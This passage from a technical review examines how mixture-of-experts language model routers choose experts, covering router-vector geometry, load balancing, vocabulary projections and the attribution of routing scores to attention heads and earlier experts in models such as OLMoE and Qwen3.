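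$$\nabla_{r_e}\mathcal{L} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_e}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \ell_e} = g_e\,\nabla_y\mathcal{L}\cdot\left(E_e(x) - y\right)$$

The second formula holds for a softmax over the selected logits. It includes $y$ because raising one softmax weight lowers the others. Ahrac and colleagues write out only the effect on the expert's own weight $g_e$. The number is negative if the expert's output would reduce the loss more than the layer's combined output does. Gradient descent steps against the gradient, so in that case it adds a positive multiple of $x$ to the router vector. If the expert's output is worse than the combined output, gradient descent subtracts a positive multiple of $x$.

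The weights on the expert's input side follow the same pattern. Let $u_k$ be a row of $W_e^{\text{up}}$ and $w_k$ the matching row of $W_e^{\text{gate}}$. The expert uses $u_k$ only in the product $u_k \cdot x$, so

$$\nabla_{u_k}\mathcal{L} = \delta_k\,x, \qquad \delta_k = g_e\left[(W_e^{\text{down}})^\top \nabla_y\mathcal{L}\right]_k \mathrm{SiLU}(w_k \cdot x)$$

The gradient on $w_k$ is also a multiple of $x$, with a different coefficient. So each token an expert processes moves its router vector and all of its input rows along the same line, though by different amounts and sometimes in opposite directions. Ahrac and colleagues call this "geometric coupling".

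Adding up all the steps of plain gradient descent gives an expression for the trained router vector and for the score of a new token:

$$r_e = r_e^{(0)} + \sum_t \alpha_t x_t, \qquad r_e \cdot x = r_e^{(0)} \cdot x + \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot x)$$

Here $r_e^{(0)}$ is the random starting vector, $t$ runs over the training tokens that went to the expert, and $\alpha_t$ is positive where the expert did better than the layer's combined output. A new token scores highly if it resembles past tokens that the expert handled well. Suppose only two past tokens matter, with $\alpha$ values of 0.5 and −0.2, and a new token's dot products with them are 4 and 5. The first adds 2 to the new token's score and the second subtracts 1.

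Real training departs from this formula. Developers usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so the steps no longer point exactly along $x$. Its momentum and weight decay also move router vectors on tokens that give them no gradient. Ahrac and colleagues accept that under AdamW the shared history makes a router vector likely to align with its expert but does not guarantee it. *Redesign Mixture-of-Experts Routers with Manifold Power Iteration* (2026) also points out that the standard design does not constrain router vectors to reflect their experts' weights.

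The other departure is that the past inputs $x_t$ came from earlier versions of the model. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) splits the change in a token's logits from one training step to the next into two parts. With primes for the values after the step, the split is

$$\Delta\ell = \underbrace{(R' - R)\,x + (b' - b)}_{\text{change in the router}} + \underbrace{R'\,(x' - x)}_{\text{change in the input}}$$

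The second part is the change caused by other layers now representing the same text differently. A router vector can therefore contain traces of inputs that the finished model would no longer produce, and its similarity to those inputs means little.

### Does the coupling survive in trained models?

Ahrac and colleagues looked for the coupling in OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. For the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles, they compared a selected expert's router score with the lengths of its preactivation vectors, $W_e^{\text{gate}}x$ and $W_e^{\text{up}}x$. They standardised scores and lengths within each layer and expert, so the comparison is between different tokens at the same expert. In all three models, tokens with higher scores had longer vectors of both kinds.

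That comparison concerns tokens the expert had already received. The router chooses between experts for each token, so comparing experts on the same token is closer to the question. For about 3,000 tokens per model, the researchers computed the preactivations of every expert, including those the router had not selected. The table gives the average difference between selected and unselected experts, in standard deviations.

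| Model | Gate difference | Layers above zero | Up difference | Layers above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

In OLMoE, the router picks experts that respond more strongly than usual to the token. In each of the two larger models, this is true of only one of the two input matrices, and which one differs between the models. So a router score is better at predicting how strongly an expert responds to a token routed to it than at predicting whether the chosen experts respond more strongly than the others.

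A long input vector tends to enlarge both scores and preactivations, which could on its own produce the correlation between them. To check whether the match between router vector and expert mattered, Ahrac and colleagues shuffled the experts within each layer of a model they had trained. At every checkpoint after initialisation, the true pairs had a higher correlation than the shuffled ones. The correlation rose early in training and later declined somewhat. In OLMoE's public checkpoints, the correlation followed a similar course. It was present at the first checkpoint examined, after 5,000 steps, and weakened after 20,000 steps but stayed positive to the end, at 1.22 million steps.

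### Load balancing and what router vectors share

The derivation so far covers only the prediction loss. The usual load-balancing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of assignments that expert $i$ receives and $P_i$ is its average probability under a softmax over *all* experts. Every logit enters that softmax, which is why this loss moves every router vector by a multiple of $x$ on every token. Ahrac and colleagues expected this to make the vectors more alike.

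They tested this by training two models with about a billion parameters from the same starting weights on 50 billion tokens. Each model had nine expert layers with 64 experts. One used the load-balancing loss, while the other balanced its experts by adjusting a bias for each expert, which sends no gradient to the router vectors. They then measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of router vectors in the same layer.

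| Layer (counting from 0) | With load-balancing loss | With adjusted biases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The part of a router vector that all the experts share can't explain why the router chose one of them, and these averages imply how large that part is. If the 64 vectors in a layer have equal length, about 62% of their squared length lies in their common mean when their average similarity is 0.61, and 22% when it is 0.21. Centring removes this mean. Without centring, a projection of a router vector from a model with the higher average would mostly describe what all the experts share.

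The source of the common part is less certain than Ahrac and colleagues suggest. They attribute it to the balancing gradients, which all point along $x$ and could build up the average input in every vector. But a softmax does not change when all logits rise by the same amount, so the balancing gradients on the $N$ router vectors sum to zero on each token. Under plain gradient descent, the load-balancing loss therefore cannot move the mean router vector. It can still raise the similarity by shrinking the differences between vectors, and AdamW's rescaling can stop the gradients from cancelling, which lets the mean move. The first model was also trained with a z-loss, which the second lacked. The z-loss penalises large logits, and its gradients push all the router vectors of a layer in the same direction along $x$, so it is at least as plausible a source of the common part. A third model trained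 with only the load-balancing loss would separate the two effects.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, model each input as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is a direction that all tokens share and $\xi_i$ varies between tokens. They prove that, for small logits, a router that nearly minimises a simplified load-balancing loss must give $\mu$ almost the same score for every expert, so the shared direction has almost no influence on the choice. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, tokens become more alike with depth, but the router aligns less with their most strongly shared direction than with the next two. They did not see this pattern in Trinity-Mini-Base or Moonlight 16B, both trained without the loss. Trinity-Mini-Base also used a different optimiser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

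### A router made of averages

If router vectors are summaries of past inputs, then explicit summaries should make a usable router. Ahrac and colleagues built one. For each expert it keeps a running average $c_e$ of the inputs the expert has received, and after each small batch it mixes in 1% of the new average:

$$c_e \leftarrow 0.99\,c_e + 0.01\,\bar{x}_e, \qquad \text{score}_e(x) = \frac{c_e \cdot x}{\|c_e\|\,\|x\|} + b_e$$

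An automatic rule raises the bias $b_e$ of experts that receive too few tokens and lowers it for those that receive too many. This router has no parameters trained by gradient descent. The table compares this router with two learned routers in the same billion-parameter model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeds the average.

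| Router | Perplexity, training text | Perplexity, C4 web text | Excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, load-balancing loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 52.6% |
| Learned, adjusted biases | 15.01 | 20.40 | 8.4% |
| Running averages | 15.40 | 21.01 | 3.7% |

Using the averages gave a training perplexity 2.6% higher than the better learned router's. Ahrac and colleagues take this as evidence that tracking averages is a substantial part of what learned routers do. But the experts in each model adapted to the router they were trained with, and they may be able to adapt to many kinds. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, report that five structurally different routing schemes predicted text equally well in models of around 80 million parameters. If very different routers perform alike, similar performance is weak evidence that two routers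 work the same way.

The averages' prediction error was 0.061 nats higher than the learned routers' on the rarest tenth of target tokens, but no higher on the most frequent ones. These models select six experts per token, and the averages' error was 0.044 nats higher when the sixth and seventh experts had nearly equal scores, compared with 0.016 when the gap was wide. Learned routers therefore contain something that the averages lack, and it matters more when the choice is close. "It resembles the expert's usual tokens" is also a less satisfying reason for those close choices.

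### Removing the router direction from an expert's input

A router vector determines which tokens an expert gets, but the expert's own computation might not use the information along that vector. Ahrac and colleagues tested this in OLMoE, one layer at a time. They let the router choose experts and weights as usual, then removed the component along each selected expert's router vector from that expert's input. For comparison, they removed components along 32 other directions, derived from the expert's input weights and made perpendicular to the router vector. They scored each version on 176 text sequences with 512 predictions each.

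In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median control did. The largest ratio was at layer 12, where the loss rose by 0.089 nats per token, compared with 0.0016 for the median control. The largest absolute rise was 0.178 at layer 15, but the median control there also raised the loss by 0.112. At layer 13, removing the router direction slightly lowered the loss, and all 32 controls gave a higher loss than that.

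The median is a lenient standard. Removing the router direction did more damage than removing any of the control directions only at layer 14, though it ranked between second and fifth in most other layers. The comparison is also uneven. The router selects an expert when the input has a large component along that expert's router vector, at least relative to the competing experts, so removing that component may take away more of the input than removing the component along a typical control direction. The researchers also used whole router vectors, so they removed the part common to all experts along with the part specific to each. Centring the router vectors and using controls that remove equally large components would show more clearly whether experts use the information that got them selected.

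### Explaining a choice by resemblance

On this account, the router chose an expert because the token's input resembled inputs the expert had received before. It chose expert $e$ over its rival $q$ because the input resembled $e$'s past tokens more than $q$'s, which means that $(r_e - r_q)\cdot x$ is positive when there is no bias. Nobody stores the billions of training inputs or their weights $\alpha_t$, but one can run the finished model on new text, collect tokens that go to each of the two experts, and show a reader those whose inputs are most similar to the one in question.

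Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick make a related argument without reference to training. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the directions along which a model's inputs vary most. For any two tokens with inputs $x$ and $x'$, they show that

$$\|Rx - Rx'\| \le \|R\,\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(x - x')\| + \|R(I-\Pi)(x - x')\|$$

This follows from splitting the difference $x - x'$ into its part along those directions and the remainder. If the remainder is small, two similar inputs must have similar logits. The researchers checked this on pairs of tokens from 16 passages of web text, at the middle layer of five models. Pairs with similar inputs always had similar logits, and some pairs with dissimilar inputs did too.

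The paper's abstract describes similarity between hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" for similar use of experts. Its plots support only sufficiency, and the paper later acknowledges that tokens with different hidden states can activate similar experts. This can happen because the hidden states may differ mainly in directions that don't affect the router's choice. An explanation based on similarity should therefore measure it within the centred visible part of the hidden state. Even then, two tokens with nearly equal logits can be sent to different experts when the logit gap between the last selected expert and the first unselected one is small.

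Another result supports the view that routers are fitted to the kind of text they saw in training. When Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of a passage, the highest softmax probability fell, so the routers' scores were less distinct. The router inputs also aligned less well with the router weights.

It is easy to verify that a token's input is close to those of 20 other tokens, but often hard to work out what they have in common. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the answer was often unexpected. The overlap in experts between different models' answers to the same maths question was about 60%, no higher than between entirely different questions. In deep layers, unrelated prompts sometimes used almost the same experts. They conclude that understanding why experts specialise is at least as hard as understanding how a model arranges its hidden states. Explaining a router's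 choice by resemblance therefore still requires finding out which properties of the residual stream make two inputs similar.

### From a router vector to a list of tokens

The second way to read a router vector is to centre it, multiply it by the learned gain, and compare the result, $\gamma \odot \tilde r_e$, with the vocabulary. This method does not use the tokens' history.

Let $w_t$ be the embedding of token $t$. It is one of the terms in the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the centred logit is $(\gamma \odot \tilde r_e)\cdot w_t$ divided by $\mathrm{RMS}(h')$. The divisor depends on the context. Leaving it out gives one fixed score for each token in the vocabulary:

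$$\text{in}_e(t) = (\gamma \odot \tilde r_e)\cdot w_t$$

Sorting by this score produces a ranked list of *input* tokens. A token near the top raises the expert's logit, relative to the average expert, by being the current token. Replacing $\tilde r_e$ with $r_e - r_q$ gives the ranking for a choice between experts $e$ and $q$.

The list for the unembedding matrix has a different meaning. Let $u_t$ be the unembedding vector of token $t$ and $\gamma_{\text{f}}$ the gain of the model's final normalisation. Moving the final stream along $\gamma_{\text{f}} \odot u_t$ makes the model more likely to predict $t$, so the relevant score is

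$$\text{out}_e(t) = (\gamma \odot \tilde r_e)\cdot(\gamma_{\text{f}} \odot u_t)$$

Here a token near the top of the list is a possible *next* token. If earlier layers have already written its direction into the stream, the expert's logit is higher. The list does not show what the expert does once selected, because the formula does not include the expert's output weights.

Centring the router vectors can reverse an expert's token ranking. In a two-expert example, the router vectors are $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, the gains are 1, and the embeddings are $(4,0.2)$ for "the" and $(1,2)$ for the French "le". The mean router vector is $(3,0)$, so the first expert's centred vector is $(0,1)$. "The" scores higher than "le" with that expert's original vector, but lower with its centred vector.

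| Token | Score with $r_1$ | Score with centred $\tilde r_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| the | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| le | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Without centring, "the" seems to be the best match for the first expert, but it has almost the same score for the second, whereas "le" distinguishes the first expert from the second.

### Part of speech and depth

Li and colleagues measured the direct contribution of token embeddings as part of a decomposition that also covers attention heads and earlier experts. They used the first 32 tokens of 1,000 web texts and held the divisor fixed at its actual value. For each token, they combined the contributions to all 64 experts of an OLMoE layer into one vector. They then plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay together.

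Most of the vectors clustered by part of speech. Function words such as determiners and conjunctions formed separate clusters, while content words such as nouns and verbs were mixed together. Li and colleagues suggest that content words overlap because many, such as "drink", can be more than one part of speech. A plot for Qwen3-30B-A3B is also coloured by part of speech.

The clusters in the plot may have causes other than grammar. The points appear to be occurrences of tokens, since a second version colours them by position. Every occurrence of "the" has the same embedding, and its contributions differ only by the divisor, so a very common word would form a tight cluster even if it had nothing in common with other determiners. The vectors were also not centred, so some of the clustering may reflect contributions that are equal for all experts. Finally, most function words are frequent, so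 either grammar or frequency could separate them from other words.

Ternovtsii and Bilak addressed the last point in their own model, which places tokens and experts in a 64-dimensional space and routes by cosine similarity. They compared function words with the 50 most frequent content words, such as "time" and "city", and with rarer content words. At all eight layers, grammatical class separated the tokens better than frequency did. Even pairs of function and content words with similar frequencies lay apart. This makes it more likely that the pattern in OLMoE is partly grammatical, although their model uses a different kind of router and they measured routing positions that already include context, not embeddings alone.

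Li and colleagues also measured how much each token's contributions vary across the experts of a layer. This variance is a good measure of influence, because a contribution that is equal for all experts doesn't affect the choice and has zero variance. The variance was high in the first two layers and then fell rapidly with depth. Some decline is expected, because every layer adds to the stream while the embedding stays the same, so the divisor grows and the embedding's contribution shrinks. An input list can therefore explain a good part of the router's choice in the first layers, but very little of it in later ones.

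An experiment by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick is consistent with this. They placed the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a programming text and compared the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The two selections overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers. The token's identity can still matter when the embedding's direct contribution is low. Attention heads and experts in early layers can read the embedding and write related information back into the stream, and that information then counts as their contribution.

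The contributions of a text's first token formed a separate cluster, although an embedding does not depend on position. Li and colleagues suspect that the first token's residual stream is unusually large, which would increase the divisor. The strength of a token's contribution can therefore vary even though its place in an input list is fixed.

### Predicted next tokens: a method without a test

Projecting vectors through the unembedding matrix is a well-established technique. Its best-known form, the logit lens, applies the matrix to the residual stream at intermediate layers to see what the model would predict from there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the technique's use on attention heads, individual neurons and the decoder directions of dictionary features. For mixtures of experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak apply it to what experts write into the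 stream, as does *MoE Lens* (2026). None of this work projects router vectors, and there seem to be no published direct tests of the method on them. Results on expert outputs don't establish whether it works on router vectors, because an expert may well receive tokens because of one property and write something unrelated.

Studies of other vectors do show what could go wrong. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) applied the logit lens to 100 dictionary features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models and kept the top 20 tokens for each feature. They then tested whether the feature was active on these tokens and whether amplifying it made the model predict them. The lists tended to match the input in the first half of the layers and the output in the last third. In the layers between, they matched neither very well. Few features scored highly on both tests.

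For example, a feature at layer 8 had an unembedding list made up of spellings of "primary". The feature was active on that word, but when the researchers amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly wrote "school", as though continuing from "primary". It would therefore have been wrong to read the list as a prediction of the model's output. Gemma-2 uses a single matrix for embedding and unembedding, which may be why its unembedding lists can show input tokens. In gpt-oss-20b the two matrices are separate, so its lists may not behave the same way.

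Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trace*, provide indirect evidence that routing and vocabulary directions are related. They grouped vocabulary directions in the hidden states of reasoning models into 64 axes, with names such as "caution" and "arithmetic", and fitted a linear regression that estimates a model's position on each axis from how much it uses each expert in three layers. Averaged over a whole solution to a maths problem, the median correlation between estimated and actual position was 0.69 to 0.86, depending on the model and its settings. From the routing of a single token, it was 0.42 to 0.48. The selection of experts therefore carries information about directions that correspond to words, but the regression learned its own weights for combining experts, so the result does not show whether projecting any one router vector would reveal those words.

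### When the list is wrong

Both lists depend on the assumption that a layer's residual stream uses the same directions for words as the embedding or unembedding matrix. Zhang and colleagues call this basis alignment and warn that it is least reliable in intermediate layers. They classify evidence from vocabulary projection as correlational and recommend it for generating hypotheses. This criticism applies less to the input score, because the embedding is a term in the stream and the formula gives its exact direct contribution, up to the divisor. In the middle of a model, however, that contribution is a small share of the total. The output score has no such guarantee at any layer, because a middle layer may represent an upcoming word in a direction that later layers still have to convert to the one the unembedding matrix uses.

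Token frequency distorts the rankings in two ways. First, a dot product grows with the length of the token's vector, which can depend on how often the token occurred in training, so tokens with long vectors crowd both ends of the list for every expert. Dividing by the length ranks tokens by angle instead, but it can promote rare tokens. Second, the rankings ignore how often each token occurs in the text being processed. A token that occurs once in a million words can head the list and account for almost none of the expert's selections, while "the" accounts for many of them from far down the list.

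A router vector may also correspond to no token. Properties such as "inside a quotation" or "second half of a long sum" have no single word, yet sorting the vocabulary always puts some token at the top. Even if the 201,088 token vectors of gpt-oss-20b pointed in random directions in its 2,880 dimensions, the best match for an arbitrary vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08. In the real vocabulary, related words have similar vectors, so even an arbitrary direction may produce a list that looks coherent. A fair test is whether readers find the real lists clearly more coherent than lists for random mixtures of the same layer's router vectors.

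Some designs avoid the projection. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) labels each expert with the tokens that most often go to it. In the first layer of its model, "film" goes with a weight of 0.95 to an expert whose top tokens include "film" and "movie", and "December" goes to an expert for month names. These labels come from counting observed selections, not from the geometry of the weights, and anyone can count selections for a linear router too. The paper nevertheless presents the labels as an advantage of cosine routing over linear routers, whose choices it says need further analysis.

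Such counts could also provide the missing test. One could measure, on new text, how much more often the router selects an expert when the current token is among the top 20 on that expert's projected list. For an unembedding list, one would check the token the model is about to predict instead. The controls would be lists from other experts in the same layer, matched for token frequency. The test needs no training and only one run of the model over a sample of text.

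## Tracing a choice to attention heads and earlier experts

A token's embedding has little direct influence on routers after about the first two layers. A colon in a clock time goes to different experts than a colon before a list, and the information behind this difference must therefore reach most routers through attention heads and earlier experts. Li and colleagues calculate how much each head and earlier expert adds to an expert's score. Their method needs no training because the model already computes all the required quantities.

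### Splitting a logit by component

Let $z$ be any term in the sum that makes up the stream $h'$: the token embedding, an attention output or the output of an earlier expert layer. Li and colleagues hold the RMSNorm divisor at the value it had for the token in question and apply it to every term. The contribution of $z$ to the logit of expert $e$ is then

$$s_e(z) = \frac{(\gamma \odot r_e)\cdot z}{\mathrm{RMS}(h')}$$

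and the logit at layer $L$, counting from 1, is

$$\ell_e = s_e(\text{embedding}) + \sum_{i=1}^{L} s_e(\text{attention output}_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} s_e(\text{expert-layer output}_i)$$

A router with biases adds $b_e$. The contributions add up exactly to the token's logit, although Li and colleagues call the fixed divisor an approximation. The approximation matters only when estimating what the logit would have been without a term, because removing the term would change the divisor. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses the same technique to split the output logits of the language model Chinchilla into contributions from attention heads and feed-forward layers. A few components had moderately large direct effects, and many had small ones.

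Attention outputs split further. For the token at position $i$, a layer with $H$ heads adds

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{p=1}^{i} A^h_{i,p}\,W^h_O\,v^h_p$$

Here $v^h_p$ is the "value" vector that head $h$ computes from position $p$, the attention weight $A^h_{i,p}$ is the share of the head's attention on that position, and the matrix $W^h_O$ converts the result into a vector of the stream's size. Each product inside the double sum is a vector in the stream, so applying the formula for $s_e$ to it gives a contribution for each pair of head and source token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) earlier split each head's contribution to a model's output by source token in the same way.

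The output of an expert layer is $\sum_j g_j E_j(x)$, so it splits into one term $g_jE_j(x)$ for each selected expert. Each expert's output is a weighted sum of the columns of $W^{\text{down}}_j$, so it could be split further by neuron. Li and colleagues give that formula but leave its use to later work.

The number of terms grows quickly as the breakdown gets finer. OLMoE's last router receives 32 terms at the level of layers and 377 at the level of heads and experts (the embedding, 256 heads and 120 selected experts). For the 32nd token in a text, splitting the heads by source token raises the total to 8,313.

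To explain why the router chose expert $e$ over its rival $q$, we replace $r_e$ with $r_e - r_q$ in the formula, and the contributions then add up to the routing margin. Li and colleagues instead summarise each component's contributions to all the experts of a layer, because they want to know which components influence routing in general.

### Variance as a measure of influence

Their main summary is the variance of a component's contributions across the $N$ experts of the receiving layer:

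$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N}\left(s_e(z) - \bar s(z)\right)^2$$

where $\bar s(z)$ is the average contribution. Subtracting the average builds centring into the measure. Doubling the length of a component quadruples its variance. A long vector can still have a low variance, because a router reads only a few directions of the stream, as Ye and colleagues showed. In OLMoE, the longest outputs tended to come from the deep layers, and many of them had no particularly high variance.

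Variance has two weaknesses as a measure of influence on a particular choice. First, it counts all experts equally, including those never close to selection. The example below splits the logits of four experts into three parts. The router selects two of the four.

| Component | A | B | C | D | Variance | Contribution to B's margin over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
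| An attention head | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.02 | +0.4 |
| Everything else | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.51 | −0.2 |
| Logit | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.31 | +0.2 |

The earlier expert has about 37 times the variance of the attention head, but it only lowers D's logit, and the router would still choose A and B without it. Without the head, B's logit would be 3.0 and C's 3.2, so the router would choose C instead of B. In OLMoE, the router leaves 56 of the 64 experts unselected for each token, so most of the terms in the variance come from experts it did not choose.

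The other weakness is that components can cancel. The variance of the complete logits is not the sum of the components' variances, because it also includes their covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \sum_z \mathrm{Var}(z) + 2\sum_{z<z'}\mathrm{Cov}(z,z')$$

In the table, the three variances add up to 1.28, and the covariances account for the other 1.03. Covariances can also be negative. If one component contributes 2 and −2 to the logits of two experts and another contributes −2 and 2, each has a variance of 4, but their contributions cancel.

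Real models contain such pairs. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes heads and feed-forward layers in a small transformer that erase directions written by earlier layers, and shows that attributing the output to individual components can therefore be misleading. When contributions cancel, their absolute values add up to more than the net result, so a component's share depends on which total one divides by. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that, for the same predictions and attributions, the number of components needed to account for 90% of a model's prediction differed by two to three orders of magnitude between conventions for handling cancellation.

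Using each component's covariance with the complete logits partly solves this problem. These covariances add up exactly to $\mathrm{Var}(\ell)$, and a pair of components that cancel adds nothing to the total. In the example, the earlier expert gets 55%, the head 0.4% and everything else 44%. This accounts for cancellation but still gives the decisive head almost no credit. Only measuring contributions to the margin gives the head credit for deciding the choice.

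### Promotion and inhibition

Variance has no sign, so Li and colleagues add two measures that do. The average positive score and the average negative score are

$$\mathrm{APS}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e:\,s_e(z)>0} s_e(z), \qquad \mathrm{ANS}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e:\,s_e(z)<0} s_e(z)$$

Li and colleagues say that a component "promotes" the experts it scores positively and "inhibits" those it scores negatively. They find that in OLMoE the positive scores of attention layers come mainly from the first two layers. The negative scores come from the first layer and from layers close to the receiving router, and they grow with depth. Li and colleagues conclude that promotion tends to be local and inhibition more global.

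These measures do not use centred scores, which undermines the conclusion. Suppose a component contributes −0.3, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.2 to four experts. By this definition it inhibits all four, but it raises the second and fourth relative to the others. Centring turns the scores into −0.05, 0.05, −0.05 and 0.05. Centred scores always add up to zero, so their average positive and average negative scores are equal in size. Any difference between the two measures in the uncentred data therefore comes from the average score $\bar s(z)$, which has no effect on the choice.

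The z-loss may explain why most scores in OLMoE are negative. In its usual form, it is the square of $\log\sum_e \exp(\ell_e)$. With 64 equal logits, it is zero when each logit is −4.16, so training with it favours components that lower all the logits together.

### Expert layers outweigh attention layers

Li and colleagues applied the method to OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral has 32 layers, each of which routes a token to two of eight experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 27 layers. The first is an ordinary feed-forward layer, and each of the others routes a token to six of 64 experts and has two shared experts that process every token.

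For attention and expert layers, the researchers used the first 32 tokens of each of 5,000 web pages from the C4 collection. They computed each measure for every token, then averaged over positions and samples, leaving out the first position because it behaved very differently. They count layers from 0, so their "layer 1" is the model's second layer. The layer numbers below follow theirs until the discussion of prediction.

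In OLMoE, the largest contribution from attention was from layer 0 to the router in the same layer. An attention layer's influence generally faded as the receiving router got deeper. Expert layers usually had a higher variance than attention layers, except at the routers of layers 0 to 3. Layer 0 has to be an exception because no expert layer comes before its router. Li and colleagues attribute the greater influence of expert layers partly to their larger outputs.

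Expert layers 1 and 4 stood out in OLMoE because they had a high variance at many later routers, and the variance did not decline steadily with distance. They form two stripes in a plot of sending layers against receiving layers. The other three models also have stripes, though some of these sending layers have only a somewhat higher variance than their neighbours. Qwen3-30B-A3B has several stripes, and some come from attention layers.

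The patterns in OLMoE were nearly the same on a set of mathematical reasoning problems. They also persisted when Li and colleagues changed the number of selected experts from 8 to 4, 16 or all 64, and when they replaced the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth, tenth or last. The researchers suggest that the selected experts are partly redundant. So the average flow of influence between layers doesn't depend much on which expert fills the last slot, though the reasons for a single token's routing may be less stable.

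Averaging over tokens also hides whether a component's contribution changes from token to token. A component that writes the same vector on every token can have a high variance, but it favours the same experts every time, so it can't be the reason two tokens went to different experts. One could remove this constant part by subtracting the component's average contribution over all tokens before computing the variance.

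### A few influential experts

The stripes in OLMoE come from expert 9 in layer 1 and expert 14 in layer 4. For both experts, the variance peaks at about layer 6, rises again near layer 10 and then declines. Expert 30 in layer 2 becomes steadily more influential up to the last layer.

The paper plots the variance of single experts on a scale that runs to 6, while the scale for whole layers ends at about 0.6. This suggests that the researchers averaged an expert's variance only over the tokens it processed, which in OLMoE is one token in eight on average. If so, the two experts would influence a minority of tokens very strongly, rather than all tokens moderately.

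In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 68 in layer 1 strongly influences the next layer's router but few routers after that. Expert 92 in layer 2 has the greatest influence on the later layers, and expert 82 in layer 3 has a smaller influence that also persists. By contrast, the influence of five experts between layers 21 and 33 mostly builds up over several layers and then fades.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies the same three early experts by the extreme size of their outputs. The largest values in their outputs were 744, 540 and 430, compared with 63.5 for the next expert in the model. Each ranks among the top three experts in its layer by variance.

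However, experts with extreme outputs do not always have a strong influence on routing. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the two "super experts" rank only 7th and 55th by variance among the 64 experts of their layers. The one in Mixtral ranks last of eight at the next router, although it has a high variance at layers 28 to 31. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues' averages leave out the first position, where super experts have their most extreme effects. *Unveiling Super Experts* found that, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, routers give these experts exceptionally high scores on the first token of a text, which then attracts much of the attention from later tokens. The routers spread their scores more evenly on other tokens.

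### Do the two experts in OLMoE cancel each other?

To check that variance reflects influence, Li and colleagues set the contributions of each expert in OLMoE's layer 1 to zero, one expert at a time, and ranked the experts of later layers again by their remaining scores. They measured how many places the originally selected experts moved on average:

$$\mathrm{AARV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in \text{top-}K}\left|\mathrm{rank}_{\text{before}}(e) - \mathrm{rank}_{\text{after}}(e)\right|$$

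Removing the contributions of expert 9 changed the rankings far more than removing those of any other expert in the layer. Across the experts in each layer, variance and rank change had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 at layer 5, 0.71 at layer 10 and 0.58 at layer 15, where 1 would mean that both measures put the experts in the same order. So variance is a reasonable guide to how much a component changes the ranking of experts. But a change in rank doesn't always change which experts are selected, because an expert that falls from first to fifth place in OLMoE is still selected.

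Li and colleagues then ran the model with one expert's output at a time set to zero, keeping the original routing. Removing expert 9 of layer 1 made the stripes from layers 1 and 4 both disappear. Removing expert 14 of layer 4 made the stripe from layer 4 disappear and the one from layer 1 become faint. Removing expert 18 of layer 1, which had the second-highest variance in that layer, affected neither stripe. The researchers conclude that expert 9 first activates expert 14, and that both must then be present to influence later routers.

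The formula for $s_e(z)$ suggests a more modest role for the two experts. Expert 9 writes its output before layer 4 runs, so removing expert 14 cannot change that output, nor can it change the router vectors or gains of later layers. The only other quantity in the formula is the divisor, which must have grown considerably to make the contributions of layer 1 fade. Removing a vector from a sum makes the sum longer only if the vector pointed partly against the rest. So unless later layers produced much larger outputs once expert 14 was removed, expert 14 must normally cancel a large part of what is in the stream. The most likely candidate is the output of expert 9.

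This would explain the other observations too. Expert 14 would write little when expert 9 is absent because it would have nothing to cancel. Both stripes begin at layer 5, as expected if the output of expert 9 enlarges the divisor until layer 4 removes that output. After layer 4 the divisor is smaller, but the decomposition still lists the two large, nearly opposite outputs as separate terms, so both have high variance.

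If this is right, the two most noticeable influences on routing in OLMoE largely offset each other, and their joint effect could be small. The ranking test wouldn't show this, because it removes expert 9's contributions but leaves expert 14's in place. Adding the two experts' scores for each token before computing the variance would test it directly, and would require no model runs beyond those that produced the original results.

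### Attention heads

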